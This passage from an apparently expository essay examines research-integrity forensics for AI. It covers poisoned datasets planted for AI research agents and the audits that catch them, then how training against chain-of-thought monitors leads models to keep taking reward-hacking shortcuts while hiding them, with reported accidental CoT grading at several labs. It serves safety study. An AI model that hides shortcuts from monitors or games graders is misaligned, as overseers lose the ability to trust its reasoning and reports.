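| A realistic joint pattern across many variables | A good model of the process, or someone else's real data | Once took expertise, now often a few prompts |
| Agreement with other people's datasets | A false result that fits what others have measured | High, because it limits what the forger can claim |
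| A third party's records | An accomplice, or access to someone else's computer | High, and someone may talk |
| A working device or sample | The effect itself | Prohibitive if the effect isn't real |

A joint pattern is harder to fake than a digit because the number of relationships grows quickly with the number of variables. A table with $n$ variables has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 20 variables make 190 pairs, and someone inventing each column separately would get many of them wrong. But a forger who starts from real data gets most of the pairs right automatically. LaCour had this advantage, since his ratings closely matched a national survey, but he could not control what the survey firm would say.

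Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested several kinds of evidence on AI research agents. For five topics, such as immigration and fertility in Europe, they altered a real public dataset to support a chosen conclusion. They put the altered version, with a misleading description, in private repositories that looked public to the agents. They gave three agents ordinary research questions that didn't mention any dataset. In 49.6% of 450 runs, the final report contained the planted finding without warning, and the agents noticed the manipulation in only 6%. Some agents described a planted dataset as a pre-registered study, though its description never claimed this.

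Telling the agents to be rigorous and critical scientists lowered the success rate to 16.7%. Adding an audit of each dataset's origin lowered it to zero. The audit covered papers that cited the dataset, social signals such as upvotes, statistical anomalies and conflicts with related datasets, and included a warning to the agents about planted data. With the audit, the agents flagged the manipulation in 77% of runs but still used the planted data in 40%.

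The two signs that best predicted a high-risk rating were conflicts with related datasets and simple anomalies, such as impossible values. A forger who knew about the audit could easily remove the anomalies, but removing the conflicts would require changing other people's data or giving up the false conclusion. The researchers hadn't tailored their planted datasets to the audit, so zero is probably a best case.

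### How training removes the sign and leaves the fault

A person who adapts to a test has to learn that it exists, work out what it measures, and decide to cheat, but a language model can adapt without doing any of this. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to produce the kinds of attempts that scored well more often.

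Suppose a coding task gives 1 point if the program passes its tests. The model can write a proper program or take a shortcut that satisfies the tests without solving the problem. The developers want to discourage shortcuts, so they deduct half a point whenever the trace mentions one. The average score is then

$$\text{score} = s - 0.5m,$$

where $s$ is the chance of passing and $m$ is 1 if the trace mentions a shortcut and 0 if it doesn't. With invented pass rates, the scores might be:

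| Attempt | Chance of passing | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work | 40% | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 90% | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 90% | 0.9 |

Training will favour the unmentioned shortcut because it scores highest. The model doesn't need to know about the score deduction or intend to hide anything, as long as some of its early attempts happen to leave the shortcut out of the trace. After training, the model takes more shortcuts even though its traces look more honest.

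In October 2026, Google reported a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. If that figure holds for shortcuts in general, every 100 shortcuts at the start had become 126 by the end, and silent ones had risen from about 11 to about 46. An auditor who only counted suspicious words in the traces would have seen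 a 61% improvement.

Google also did a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the additional shortcuts, since ordinary training for a high score could also produce those.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found the same problem in 2025 while studying a monitor that checks traces for signs of cheating. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models learned to keep cheating without revealing it in their traces.

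OpenAI then kept a policy of not grading traces directly, but it too graded some by accident. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, from May 2026, reports that an automated check found graded traces in the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear reduction in how well a monitor could read the models, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

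The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research mostly agreed, but its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains how a serious effect could escape measurement. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model revealed a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down each time, that would affect only 15 attempts in a million. This is too few to change an average noticeably, but in a very large training run it might be enough to stop the model from mentioning the goal. The review puts the chance that training suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%. If it did, an auditor would have lost the most important sentences in the traces without seeing a change in any general measure.

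Korbak and Carroll, also at OpenAI, measured how well a model can control what it writes in its trace, which is closer to deliberate adaptation. They found that models currently have too little control for this to be a major risk. But they point out that training pressure on traces could make monitoring less reliable even if models never gain such control. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control over its traces than other models, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

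### Keeping the test out of training

The obvious remedy is to keep an auditor's test out of the reward. The accidents at Google and OpenAI show that this is hard even for companies that are trying to do it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar mistakes at Anthropic that exposed reasoning traces to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for some models.

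Keeping the grader away from traces may not be enough either. Rewarding a model for how its final answers look can change how its traces look, and a new model that learns from an older model's output may inherit that model's habits. Redwood suspects both effects could matter more than the accidental grading at OpenAI.

A developer could keep a test completely secret, but then no outsider could measure its false positive rate. Imanishi-Kari's statistician could not have challenged ORI's tests if they had been secret.

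### Random deep audits

An auditor can also choose a few records at random and examine them thoroughly. If each paper has a 5% chance of selection, someone who has fabricated 20 papers has a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) of being audited at least once. Random selection also lets auditors estimate the base rate of fabrication, which they usually don't know. The examination must be thorough because Carlisle found little false data without patient-level spreadsheets, so a random check of summary tables would have caught very little.

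Deep audits take a lot of work, and they deter only authors who have something to lose. The risk of losing a career may deter a scientist, but it doesn't deter a model in the same way. If developers use the audit results as a reward, they turn the audit into another training target. They can avoid this by using the results only to decide whether to release the model or how far to trust it. Even then, if they keep adjusting the model until it passes, they are still, to some degree, optimizing it to pass the audit.

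### Plans recorded before the results

A plan recorded in advance limits how far an author can adjust an analysis to get the result they want. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents data from the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no connection. They let both agents make any choice an epidemiologist could defend.

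The first agent found that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 units of vitamin D (p = .0006). The second found practically no change (p = .855). The estimates are compatible, because the first is −0.0045 points per unit, which falls within the second agent's confidence interval of −0.0050 to 0.0060. The agents reached opposite conclusions mainly because one analysis was precise enough for a tiny effect to be statistically significant. An analysis plan fixed beforehand would have prevented either agent from choosing its analysis to suit its instructions.

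Plans help only if someone compares them with the paper. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes a project that made this comparison for 67 clinical trials in five leading medical journals. On average, each trial had added 5.4 outcomes that weren't in its plan, without disclosing them as additions.

AI agents make advance plans easier to abuse, because an analysis that took a person weeks may take an agent minutes. An author could run the study first and record the plan afterwards, or record 20 plans and publish only the one that worked. If each plan had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would again be 64%. A public registry would reveal the other 19 plans, but only to a reader who looked for them. Advance plans also don't prevent fabrication, since a forger can invent data to fit the plan.

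They are more useful for catching omissions. An auditor with a copy of Claude Fable 5's original plan, stored where the agent couldn't change it, would immediately have noticed the four runs that never started.

Fa and Culjak also want journals to require a runnable copy of each analysis, so that reviewers can have an agent try to break the main claim. Authors could run the same agent first and keep revising until the claim survived. Some would fix real weaknesses that way, but others would only find a version that this agent couldn't break.

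### Records the author can't write

Protected logs and records held by other people are the hardest evidence for an author to adapt to, because better writing doesn't change them. Gyevnár and colleagues recommend certificates from trusted third parties for public datasets. They expect citations, upvotes and downloads to become less reliable as AI systems produce more of them.

The main objection to such records is that they cover only part of the work. A signed log can show that a program ran, but not that the right sample was in the machine. Somebody also has to pay for an independent record-keeper and make sure that person stays independent.

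### When passing becomes part of the reward

A method stays useful under training if doing the work properly is the easiest way to pass it. The table applies this to the main forensic methods, and some entries are predictions that nobody has tested thoroughly.

| Method | Value once it is a training target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Digit tests and checks for natural variation | Mostly lost | The author controls every number |
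| Checks for impossible values | A flag keeps its value, a pass loses it | Possible numbers are easy to invent |
| Reading a trace for admissions | Mostly lost | Training can remove the admission and leave the act |
| Probes that read activations | Probably reduced | Training can change activations as well as words |
| Editing a trace to see whether the answer changes | Uncertain | A model could learn to follow edits without giving its real reasons |
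| Comparing runs with and without a suspected influence | Mostly kept | The influence has to go away, unless the model can recognise the test |
| Matching a report to its log | Kept if the agent can't write to the log | The report has to agree with what happened |
| Re-running code on protected data | Mostly kept | The code has to produce the number, though someone must still read it |
| Checking a formal proof | Kept | Only a valid proof passes, though someone must check the theorem's statement |
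| Running a new experiment | Kept | The result doesn't depend on how the author writes |

The methods that still work after authors adapt to them mostly check whether the reported events happened or whether the conclusion is correct. For example, a developer can reward a model for passing a sound proof checker and expect more valid proofs.

Faithfulness is harder to protect, because no outside record shows which reasons led to an answer. An auditor often can't discover an unsuspected influence unless it appears in the model's reasoning trace. To keep that evidence, a developer has to leave the traces ungraded, even when they contain admissions of cheating.
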